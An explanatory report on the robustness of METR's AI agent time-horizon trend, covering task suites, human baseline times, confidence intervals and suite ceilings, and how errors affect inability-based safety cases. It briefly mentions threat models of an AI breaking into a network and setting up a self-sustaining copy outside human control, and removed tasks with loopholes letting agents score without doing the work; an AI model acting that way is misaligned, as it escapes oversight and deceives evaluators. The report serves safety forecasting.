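# How robust AI agent time-horizon trends are as a basis for safety forecasts

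## What a task time horizon is

A task time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, introduced the measure in March 2025. The horizon of the best systems has doubled every few months since then, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) calls METR's plot of that growth "the most famous chart in AI". Forecasters and evaluators use the plot to argue about how soon AI could do dangerous things without human help.

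The systems on the chart are AI agents. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent combines a model with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as a command line, runs the commands it writes, and returns the results. This loop repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. An agent can therefore try another approach when one fails, and long technical tasks consist mostly of this kind of trial and error.

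### From human hours to a scale

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because ordinary benchmarks had become hard to interpret. Models reach the top score on new tests ever faster, and no single test usefully separates models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts both models on one scale. Precursors include AI researcher Richard Ngo's "t-AGI", which also describes an AI system by the time a human would need for the same work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR says it expects length to matter because agents often fail to string many actions together even when they have the skill for each step.

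METR tests every agent on a fixed set of tasks, called a task suite. The first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest included picking out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds). A medium-length task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and a long one was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips (8 hours). METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used an average of their successful times as the length of each task. Agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that gives its chance of success as a function of task length. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. They then plotted the horizons of successive models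 against release date, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and drew a straight line through the points. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which is how long it takes for the horizon of the best models to double. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, it was 207 days, or about seven months.

The method comes from the statistics of aptitude testing, where the analyst infers how hard a question is from how test-takers do on it. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so the time horizon is given in minutes or hours. This works only if human time predicts how hard a task is for agents, and on the first suite it did so fairly well. METR reported that models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people under four minutes, but succeeded less than a tenth of the time on tasks that take more than about four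 hours.

### What a 12-hour horizon means

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the agent works. According to METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write in one go what a programmer would build up in stages. An agent can also run for days and still have a short horizon if its work fails.

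Thomas Kwa, writing for METR nine months after the paper, described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault, so the repairs have to be done in order.

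The 50% is a success rate across tasks of a given length, some of which the agent always solves, some never, and some only sometimes. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on the first suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore a weak guide to whether GPT-5 will manage a particular two-hour job.

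The human times come from people new to the problem, such as freelance contractors, and nearly all the tasks are computer work with a checkable result, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI agent can do any two hours of anyone's work. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen is about two minutes.

### The series so far

GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds. After enlarging its suite and changing the software that runs the tests, METR (2026) estimated horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours. The "little over two hours" given above for GPT-5 is the estimate from before those changes, which shows how much a single value can move.

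That last estimate is very imprecise. As Lee points out, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. To estimate an agent's time horizon, a test needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it completes, and METR was running out of tasks the models failed. For Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, METR gave a lower bound of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its tasks.

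METR has since moved to a suite with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest round of evaluations on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the main results, drawing on a report by The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand and rounded, but the best horizon has clearly grown from minutes to days in under four years.

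### Why safety assessment wants a trend

Kwa and colleagues were concerned with dangerous AI capabilities from the start. In their introduction, they describe AI systems that develop chemical or biological weapons, or that copy themselves and adapt outside human control, and they note that many leading developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities.

A developer can set out the reasoning for such a decision in a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The simplest safety case rests on inability. Suppose that the feared act is breaking into a network and setting up a self-sustaining copy there, and that a skilled person would need 160 hours for it, about a working month. If the best agent has a horizon of 10 hours, it would usually fail. (Whether a real danger corresponds to any one task length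 is a harder question. The example simply assumes that it does.)

A safety case that relies on a model being unable to do something holds only for a limited time, because new models arrive every few months. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer who waits until a test shows the ability will start too late. The safety case therefore has to state how long the inability will last, and developers can use the time-horizon trend to convert a gap in ability into time. For example, a horizon of 10 hours must double four times to reach 160 hours, which gives the developer 16 months if each doubling takes four months.

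### Level errors and trend errors

That figure of 16 months can be wrong in two ways. A level error multiplies all horizons, old and new, by the same factor. It leaves the doubling time unchanged, since a line shifted up or down keeps its slope. A trend error grows or shrinks over time and so changes the doubling time itself. Here is the example again, with one error of each kind and a second, more distant threshold of 2,560 hours:

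| | Time until 160 hours | Time until 2,560 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As measured: 10 hours now, doubling every 4 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| Level error: all horizons are really twice as long | 12 months | 28 months |
| Trend error: horizons really double every 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |

At the nearer threshold, both errors shift the forecast date by four months. At the farther one, the level error still shifts it by four months, but the trend error shifts it by eight. In general, the time left is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(threshold ÷ horizon). A level error of factor *k* therefore shifts the date by log₂ *k* doubling times however far away the threshold is, while a trend error adds up with every doubling still to come.

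METR is confident in its forecasts because large measurement errors would change them little. It argued in 2025 that even a tenfold error in its absolute measurements would move the arrival of a given ability by only about two years (a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, at seven months each). But in the same announcement, METR also fitted the trend to models from 2024 and 2025 alone, and the forecast date for month-long tasks became about 2.5 years earlier, a larger change than a tenfold error in every horizon would have caused.

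Many of the errors are probably level errors, because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for models. A suite that happens to contain the easier ones raises every model's horizon together. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

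*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous outside reanalysis of METR's data, reached a similar result by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis covers only the human times, however, and it identifies a bias that the available data cannot rule out. If METR's stronger professionals worked on the harder tasks, the doubling time could be off too.

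An error that affects only the long tasks mainly changes the estimated time horizons of recent models, because only they do well enough for those tasks to affect their estimates. This changes the slope of the trend line. Kwa relays a version of this concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham, which is that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempt, so consistently misjudging their length could distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025.

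An error in the latest horizon tilts the trend line more when the data cover a shorter span. If the older horizons above are right but Opus 4.6's is really 6 hours, near the bottom of METR's interval, the doubling time from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, a span of 35 months, rises from about 4.6 months to 5.2. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, a span of six months, it rises from about 3.4 months to 7.7. These calculations use only pairs of points and are much cruder than a fitted line, but they show why a claim of recent acceleration is far more fragile than the long-run trend, even though the recent rate is the one forecasters most want to know.

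Some critics think both kinds of error are present and large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons at 80% success with records of AI use inside OpenAI. He finds that estimates based on METR's scale are 33 times too long for real work there, which would be a level error, and that the gap is widening, which would be a trend error. His figures rest on his own adjustments and concern a different population of tasks. An error in that direction would also make a claim of inability safer, since the agents would be weaker than they look. The dangerous errors for a safety case are horizon estimates that are too short and doubling-time estimates that are too long.

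How much error a safety argument can tolerate depends on how long it has to hold. If the developer in the example needs 12 months to build its safeguards, the argument barely holds under either of the errors in the table. It fails under both, because three doublings of three months leave only nine months. The questions for each step between the task suite and the forecast are therefore which reasonable choices change the level of the horizon and by what factor, which change the doubling time and by how much, and how large either change can be before "not yet" no longer holds for as long as the safety argument needs.

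## Which tasks are in the suite

A time horizon measures an agent's performance on a particular set of tasks. If METR replaces some of those tasks, the horizon changes even though the agent is the same. In January 2026, METR replaced or changed a large part of its suite and ran 14 models on the new version. Comparing the results from the old and new versions shows directly how much the choice of tasks affects the horizon.

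### Three collections of tasks

TH1 and TH1.1 both combine tasks from three collections. In a March 2026 analysis, METR counts 66 TH1.1 tasks from SWAA, 157 from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench.

SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of single steps that take a programmer a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. These tasks let METR estimate horizons for early models like GPT-2, which fail at almost anything longer. They matter little otherwise, since METR found that dropping them changes the horizons by less than 10%.

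HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies most of the suite's tasks and covers most of its range of task lengths, from about a minute to more than 20 hours. The molecular simulation with a bug in its input files is an HCAST task. In another group, called symbolic regression, the agent gets a dataset and has to find the formula behind it.

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) contains problems from machine-learning research, each of which METR counts as eight hours of work. In one of them, the agent receives a language model with a scrambled embedding layer (the table that turns pieces of text into numbers) and has to restore as much of the model's performance as it can. Results on a problem like this can be better or worse, with no single correct answer, and METR converts them into a pass or a fail.

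A task in the suite must be self-contained, have clear instructions, produce a result that a program can score, and pass METR's quality checks. But METR has no fixed rule for the mix of tasks, such as how many cybersecurity tasks to include at each length. In January, METR acknowledged that it had updated its pool "without having a rigid selection criteria".

Critics have mostly attacked the suite for what it leaves out. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and quotes Kwa and colleagues' own list of differences from real work. For example, none of the SWAA tasks and few of the HCAST tasks require an agent to use a limited resource sparingly, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few tasks. If those features are equally rare at every length, their absence may raise all the horizons together. A mix of tasks that changes with length is a bigger problem for the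 trend. If the one-hour tasks were mostly debugging and the eight-hour tasks mostly optimisation, a new model that was unusually good at optimisation would seem to have made a leap in the length of task it could complete. METR acknowledges in its March analysis that the kinds of task that happen to be common at a certain length have "a lot of influence" on the results.

The suite is also effectively smaller than its count of 228 tasks, because the tasks belong to only about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. An agent that solves one task in a family will often solve the others. METR corrects for this by weighting each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Removing the weights changes METR's results by less than 10%.

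### The revision of January 2026

For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. All the new tasks came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the original paper, but they had since passed its quality checks. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or a loophole that let an agent get the score without doing the work. METR also revised the human time for 26 of the changed tasks. Only 102 of the original 170 tasks carried over unchanged.

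The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31.

The new suite changed the horizons of old and new models in opposite directions:

| Model | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
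| o3 (April 2025) | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

From TH1 to TH1.1, the early values fell and the late values rose, so the trend line became steeper rather than just shifting up or down. The estimates changed most for the later GPT-4 and GPT-5. On TH1, the horizon grew from 8.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, which is four doublings in 21 months, or one every 5.2 months. On TH1.1, it grew from 3.6 minutes to 214 minutes, which is almost six doublings in the same period, or one every 3.6 months.

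A line fitted to all the models moved less than this pair, but still a lot. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite. Both versions of the long trend therefore use the same old values for those three models, which hold the line in place at its early end.

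METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, but it checked the effect of that change separately and attributes only a small share of the difference to it. The two fits also use somewhat different sets of models, because METR re-tested only 14 of the original 33. METR thinks the main reason is that the new tasks probably come from "a slightly different distribution of difficulty", so the suite now measures a slightly different trend.

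One revision could lower GPT-4's estimated horizon and raise GPT-5's because each estimate depends mostly on tasks near the agent's horizon, where its success is uncertain. For GPT-4 these are tasks of a few minutes, and for GPT-5 they are tasks of a few hours. If the new short tasks are hard for their length and the new long tasks are easy for theirs, the two estimates will move apart. Repairing faulty tasks could also move them apart, because only a strong agent benefits when a difficult task becomes solvable.

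METR's explanation for the change, a real difference between the old and new tasks, is more plausible than chance. The new doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, barely inside TH1's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR also points out that the interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, 53 of them in altered form, so chance alone should have moved the result much less than that.

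METR considers TH1.1 the better suite, and it clearly is better in that it has cleaner scoring and more long tasks. But 165 days and 131 days are each the doubling time for a particular mixture of tasks, and no fact about the models makes either one the true doubling time. A forecaster worried about attacks on computer networks, for example, would want the mixture that best resembles such attacks, and METR did not assemble either suite for that purpose.

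The difference is large enough to matter for a safety argument. In the earlier example, the best agent had a horizon of 10 hours, the danger began at 160 hours, and the developer needed 12 months to build safeguards. The four doublings from 10 to 160 hours take 21.7 months at TH1's rate since 2023 and 17.2 months at TH1.1's. At the rates since 2024, they take 14.3 months on TH1 and 11.6 months on TH1.1. The developer would therefore finish in time at TH1's rate since 2024 but not at TH1.1's, even though the revision kept most of the tasks.

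However, the revision does not explain all of the recent acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, an outside commentary on the update, described METR's much faster estimates of progress as the most relevant news, and put current growth at about tenfold per year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth per year means a doubling every 110 days, which is almost exactly the TH1 estimate for models released since 2024. The old tasks therefore already showed the acceleration, and the new tasks raised the estimate to a doubling every 89 days, or about 17-fold growth per year.

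### Few tasks near the frontier

GPT-5 almost always succeeds on ten-second tasks, so running it on another one adds very little information about its horizon. Most of the information comes from tasks near a model's horizon, and the suite has always had few of these for the best models.

During most of 2025, the best horizons were between one and four hours, and TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range (it also had 14 tasks of eight hours or more). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* cites the 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range as a weakness, but wrongly describes them as the whole test. Each one made up 7% of the tasks in the range where the leading models differed, so one faulty scoring program, or one task that happened to match a model's training, could visibly change that model's place on the chart.

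The tasks at a given length can also be unusual as a group. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. With human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI system than a 2-minute task. Fithian notes that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

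GPT-4's horizon of about 3.5 minutes was near the bottom of the flat stretch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of an hour was above it. Part of the growth between 2023 and early 2025 therefore came from small improvements in ability that produced large increases in the horizon. Since then, the best models have been in a range where longer tasks are harder, which makes the fast growth since early 2025 more impressive and harder to dismiss as an artefact of the scale. The flat stretch may be specific to these tasks, though. Another collection of 2-minute and 30-minute tasks might not have one, and the trend through 2023 and 2024 would then look different.

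### Public and private tasks

Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a result that depends on a few tasks. METR keeps most of its suite private so that developers cannot train on it, but about 15% of the tasks are public: 1 from SWAA, 28 from HCAST and all 5 from RE-Bench. A developer could have trained a model on these, on purpose or by accident, which would lead METR to overestimate its time horizon.

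To test for this, METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR then compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 had not fully mastered. Almost all of the difference came from four RE-Bench tasks. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one task, from 25% to 100% on another, from 25% to 86% on a third, and from 50% to 100% on the fourth.

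This looks suspicious, because the gains are concentrated on tasks that the model could have been trained on. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench consists of optimisation problems, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other problems of this kind. METR thinks the scores are legitimate and show how much a few tasks can influence a result. The scores do seem most likely to be legitimate, although the evidence against training on the tasks is limited to Anthropic's word and some simple checks.

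Even on METR's reading, leaving out the public tasks changes the apparent trend a lot. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. The horizon more than doubled between the two models when measured on all the tasks, but rose by less than half on the private tasks alone. As METR says, leaving out the public tasks would have been a reasonable choice from the start. That choice would have left much less evidence of an acceleration between these two models.

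### What the confidence intervals cover

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result depends on the luck of the sample by drawing new samples from the old one. It works in three stages:

1. From the roughly 80 task families, draw 80 at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families will appear two or three times and others not at all.
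2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task, draw from the agent's attempts in the same way.

METR then recalculates the weights, fits the success curve again and reads off a new horizon. It repeats this procedure many times and takes the middle 95% of the horizons as the interval. METR draws families first because an agent's results on similar tasks tend to be alike. If it drew tasks one by one, it would treat 20 variants of a problem as 20 independent pieces of evidence, and the interval would be too narrow.

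The interval therefore covers chance variation both in which tasks are in the suite and in how individual attempts turn out. The choice of tasks contributes much more. METR considers it the biggest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in each direction. GPT-5's interval on TH1.1 is typical, at 117 to 480 minutes around an estimate of 214 minutes.

Time-horizon estimates are much less uncertain when the suite has more long tasks. On TH1, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 was 21 hours, 4.4 times the estimate, which METR attributed to a shortage of data. TH1.1 has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, and the upper end fell to 12 hours, 2.3 times the estimate.

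METR's intervals leave out several other sources of error. METR calculates them as if the human times were exact, and ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by 14%. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the shape of the success curve.

More fundamentally, a bootstrap resamples only the tasks METR already has. If the suite contains no 50-hour tasks, no new sample will, and if a program can score almost every task in the suite, the same will be true of every new sample. The interval shows how much the horizon would vary among suites METR might have drawn from the same source. It doesn't measure whether that source resembles the work a forecaster cares about. The January 2026 revision came from much the same source and still moved the doubling time nearly to the edge of its interval.

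The intervals can also make differences between models look less certain than they are. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, but the models attempt the same tasks, so a suite that happens to be too easy raises all of their horizons. Two models can have widely overlapping intervals even when one is clearly better because it solves nearly every task the other solves and several more. The overlap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is therefore no reason to doubt that Opus 4.6 is the stronger model. The size of its lead is less certain, because the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks.

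### The ceiling

A suite reaches its ceiling when it has too few tasks that the best agents fail. TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. This is why METR warns about measurements above 16 hours. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

The upper end of such an interval extends beyond the longest task because of how METR fits the success curve. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and failures on long tasks determine where it crosses 50%. If an agent has failed only a few long tasks, some bootstrap samples will contain hardly any of those failures, and the curves fitted to those samples will cross 50% at a length beyond the longest task in the suite. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval, 66 hours, is more than twice the length of the longest task.

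Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and their human times are more often guesses than those for shorter tasks. She writes that it is very hard to tell different levels of ability apart in this range.

The suite's ceiling is most damaging to safety cases. A developer who wants to show that a model cannot do something needs an upper limit on its ability, but a suite at its ceiling gives only a lower limit. "At least 16 hours" could mean 20 hours or 50. If the danger begins at 160 hours and the horizon doubles every four months, a model at 16 hours leaves about 13 months. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, so the time left could be anywhere from about 17 months to about 6. A more careful estimate of the trend would not remove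 this uncertainty, because it comes from the starting point.

The ceiling also makes the trend less reliable, because the models that reach it are the newest. If METR leaves them out, the trend line stops before the period that matters most. If it enters them at their lower bounds, the line will probably be too flat. If it uses its best guess for each, the end of the line will vary widely with the results on about five tasks. A slowdown or further acceleration during the summer of 2026 could easily have gone unnoticed on TH1.1.

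### TH2 and the join between suites

METR built TH2, the suite used in the evaluations that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026, to address the ceiling. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also adds more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgment, where the models did much worse than at coding.

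Faisal's rounded doubling time of 3.6 months, which covers TH1.1 and TH2 together, is about 110 days. That lies between TH1.1's figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The latest step also fits. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months would give about 45 hours by early September, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. That is close to the working week that Faisal reports, so the ceiling does not seem to have hidden a slowdown. Newsroom America also reports that the models' abilities are still growing exponentially on tasks whose results a program can check.

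Joining two suites can distort the trend, though. If a series starts on one suite and continues on another whose tasks are easier or harder for agents at the same human length, the difference shifts only the later points and so changes the slope. If every point came from the same suite, tasks that were unusually easy or hard for agents would shift the level but not the slope.

The January revision gives an idea of how large the effect could be. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR moved it from TH1 to TH1.1. The rise from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 on TH1.1 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on TH2 seven months later looks like a doubling every four months. But if TH2 also produces horizons 55% longer than TH1.1 would for the same agent, 40 hours on TH2 corresponds to only about 26 hours on TH1.1, and the true doubling time is just over six months. If TH2 instead shortens horizons by the same factor,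 the true doubling time is about three months.

Changing the suite has little effect on the trend over a longer period. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a doubling about every 4.4 months. Correcting for a 55% difference between the suites would make that about 4.7 months. Each of these calculations uses a single pair of models, and the figures for the latest model are rounded. They suggest that a change of suite is a minor problem for the trend since 2023 but a major one for any claim about what happened during 2026.

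The best protection is to run the same models on both suites, as METR did in January, because this shows the difference between the suites directly. It works well only for models with horizons of a few hours, which both suites can measure. TH1.1 gives imprecise estimates for models near its ceiling, and a model from 2023 would fail almost every task in a suite of much longer tasks.

How an evaluator finds harder tasks can also bias the join, in either direction. If it looks for tasks that current models fail, it will tend to collect those that are unusually hard for AI, so the newest horizons will come out too short and the trend would look slower than it is. Requiring tasks that a program can score has the opposite effect. Newsroom America notes that developers have achieved their gains in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and receives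 a reward for each success, and this is easiest where a program can check the answer. A suite of such tasks would favour the newest models, because they have had the most training of this kind, and would make the trend look faster than it is for work that no program can check.

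## How long the tasks take humans

The hours in a "12-hour horizon" are how long tasks take people, while an agent's runs show which tasks it can solve. METR timed people on the tasks and, where it had no successful timing, estimated how long a person would need. An error that affects all of those times equally is a level error, and one that grows with task length is a trend error.

### From attempts to a task length

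METR calls the people it times baseliners. Kwa and colleagues describe them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST tasks, baseliners work towards a target score, and METR counts an attempt as a success only if it reaches that score.

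People made more than 800 attempts at the first suite's tasks, totaling 2,529 hours of work. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, which take seconds. On the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, they succeeded in only 286 of 558, so METR discarded almost half of those attempts when it calculated task lengths.

Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in two hours, another in eight, and the third gives up after five. METR ignores the third person and takes the geometric mean of the other two times, √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. The arithmetic mean would be five hours, or 25% more. Kwa, writing for METR, reports about the same difference across the real data.

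The geometric mean suits these data because people's speeds differ by factors. If one person takes three times as long as is typical and another takes a third as long, their geometric mean is the typical time and their arithmetic mean is 1.7 times that. Either convention is defensible, and Kwa thinks consistency matters most. Changing all the times by 25% would shift a forecast by about a third of a doubling, or less than six weeks if horizons double every four months.

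Leaving out failures is harder to defend. Kwa's reason is that baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But we know that the person who gave up after five hours would have needed more than five hours, and ignoring this makes the task look shorter than it is.

The bias is probably largest for the hardest tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that baseliners could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and that METR in effect stopped most attempts at eight hours. The contributor imagines one task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes them 1 to 100. If only attempts that finish within eight hours count, both tasks get about the same recorded length.

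METR counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long and sets the pass mark at the average score people reached in attempts of seven to nine hours. An error here would come from setting that mark too high or too low.

### When nobody has finished the task

If METR did not commission a baseline, or nobody completed the task, a researcher estimates the task's length, sometimes with an expert's help. In the original paper, 21 tasks had estimated lengths, all from HCAST. Estimates are much more common among the long tasks that now matter most. In TH1.1, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times.

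Cost is one reason. One of the paper's authors, replying to the contributor's notes, said METR had spent over $150,000 on baselines. Because about half of attempts fail, METR might need six full-length attempts to get three successful baselines for a 40-hour task. At $75 an hour, those attempts would cost $18,000 before bonuses. The same author wished for baselines on every task but expected METR to move to a different kind of safety case before it had them.

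The time estimate for the contributor's own task, for example, is weak. No baseliner completed the task, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited, and both of them earned more if the number was higher. The contributor says they were both honest but distrusts the arrangement. METR's data also list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

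Even so, when the contributor repeated METR's analysis without any estimated tasks, the forecast hardly changed. Agents would still reach month-long tasks before 2030 on the full trend, and by about 2028 on the trend since GPT-4o. The contributor suggests that METR may have estimated well, or that most of the estimated tasks were so hard that every agent failed them, in which case their exact lengths would barely have affected the fitted curves. This result was fairly reassuring for the models of early 2025, whose horizons were under two hours, but it is much less so for Claude Opus 4.6, which solves some of the hardest tasks. The contributor warned at the time that errors in the estimates might matter for later agents.

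### Who the baseliners are

Witkin considers the human times a worse problem than the artificial tasks. He points out that the HCAST team hired 140 people, mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees. The recruits made 563 attempts, about four each. That left around three times from successful attempts per task, many of them from the same people. He argues that nobody can infer how long software engineers in general take from so few people in one social circle.

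He also objects that slower workers earned more because METR paid by the hour. The rate was $50 to $100 an hour, but METR also paid bonuses. Anyone who succeeded at a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest person received a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

On a task that takes four hours on average, a baseliner paid $75 an hour earns $675 for finishing first in three hours, but $600 for taking six. Working slowly is therefore a bad strategy for anyone with a chance of being fastest. A baseliner with no such chance earns $75 more for each extra hour, so the pay scheme may have lengthened the slower times somewhat.

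In METR's account of the method's limits, Kwa does not name Witkin but addresses many of the same points. He accepts that the choice of people matters and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. He also concedes that each task has few baselines, but argues that this is statistically acceptable for estimating a trend. Adding random noise to the human times made little difference in METR's tests. Because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, even an error that grew with task length would have little effect on the doubling time.

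Suppose that METR's times are right for the shortest tasks and become steadily more inflated, until they are double the true time for the longest. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings, and the error adds one more, so the doubling time is wrong by less than 8%. The error therefore has little effect on the long-run trend, but it could badly distort a comparison of two recent models only two doublings apart if a twofold error begins between them.

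Witkin is right that the sample can't show how long an average engineer takes, which is a good reason not to read "12 hours" literally. His case against the trend is weaker. If the baseliners were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, their times would be biased, but the same bias would apply to GPT-4 and GPT-5. The bias would distort the trend only if the kind of person who supplied the times changed as the tasks got longer.

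### How noise stretches the longest horizons

In March 2026, METR analyzed how much human times vary on tasks with several successful baselines. About 80% of individual times fell within a factor of three of the task's geometric mean, which METR used as a stand-in for the task's true length. METR also checked estimates that researchers had made for some tasks before anyone was timed on them. About 80% of those estimates were within a factor of four.

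Averaging several baselines reduces the error in a task's measured length. Under METR's model of the noise, the mean of three baselines falls within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. Most of the long tasks have estimated lengths, though, which don't involve this averaging.

Errors in the time estimates roughly cancel in the middle of the suite, because some longer tasks get labels that are too short and some shorter tasks get labels that are too long. They don't cancel at the top, because there are hardly any longer tasks that could be mislabeled as shorter. Suppose a suite contains 40 tasks that really take four hours and 5 that really take 16, with nothing longer. If a tenth of the estimates are four times too long, four of the four-hour tasks will be labeled 16 hours. An agent that solves every four-hour task and no 16-hour task will then seem to solve nearly half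 of the tasks labeled 16 hours. Judged on those tasks alone, its horizon would look close to 16 hours when it is really somewhere between four and 16.

The first of two corrections METR tried was to count every task listed at more than eight hours as eight. This lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15% and changed those of older models less. A cut of that size would take Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to a little over 10. METR finds this somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the long horizons aren't due to a few wildly overestimated tasks. But the cap corrects only part of the problem, since it doesn't change the length of a two-hour task listed at six hours.

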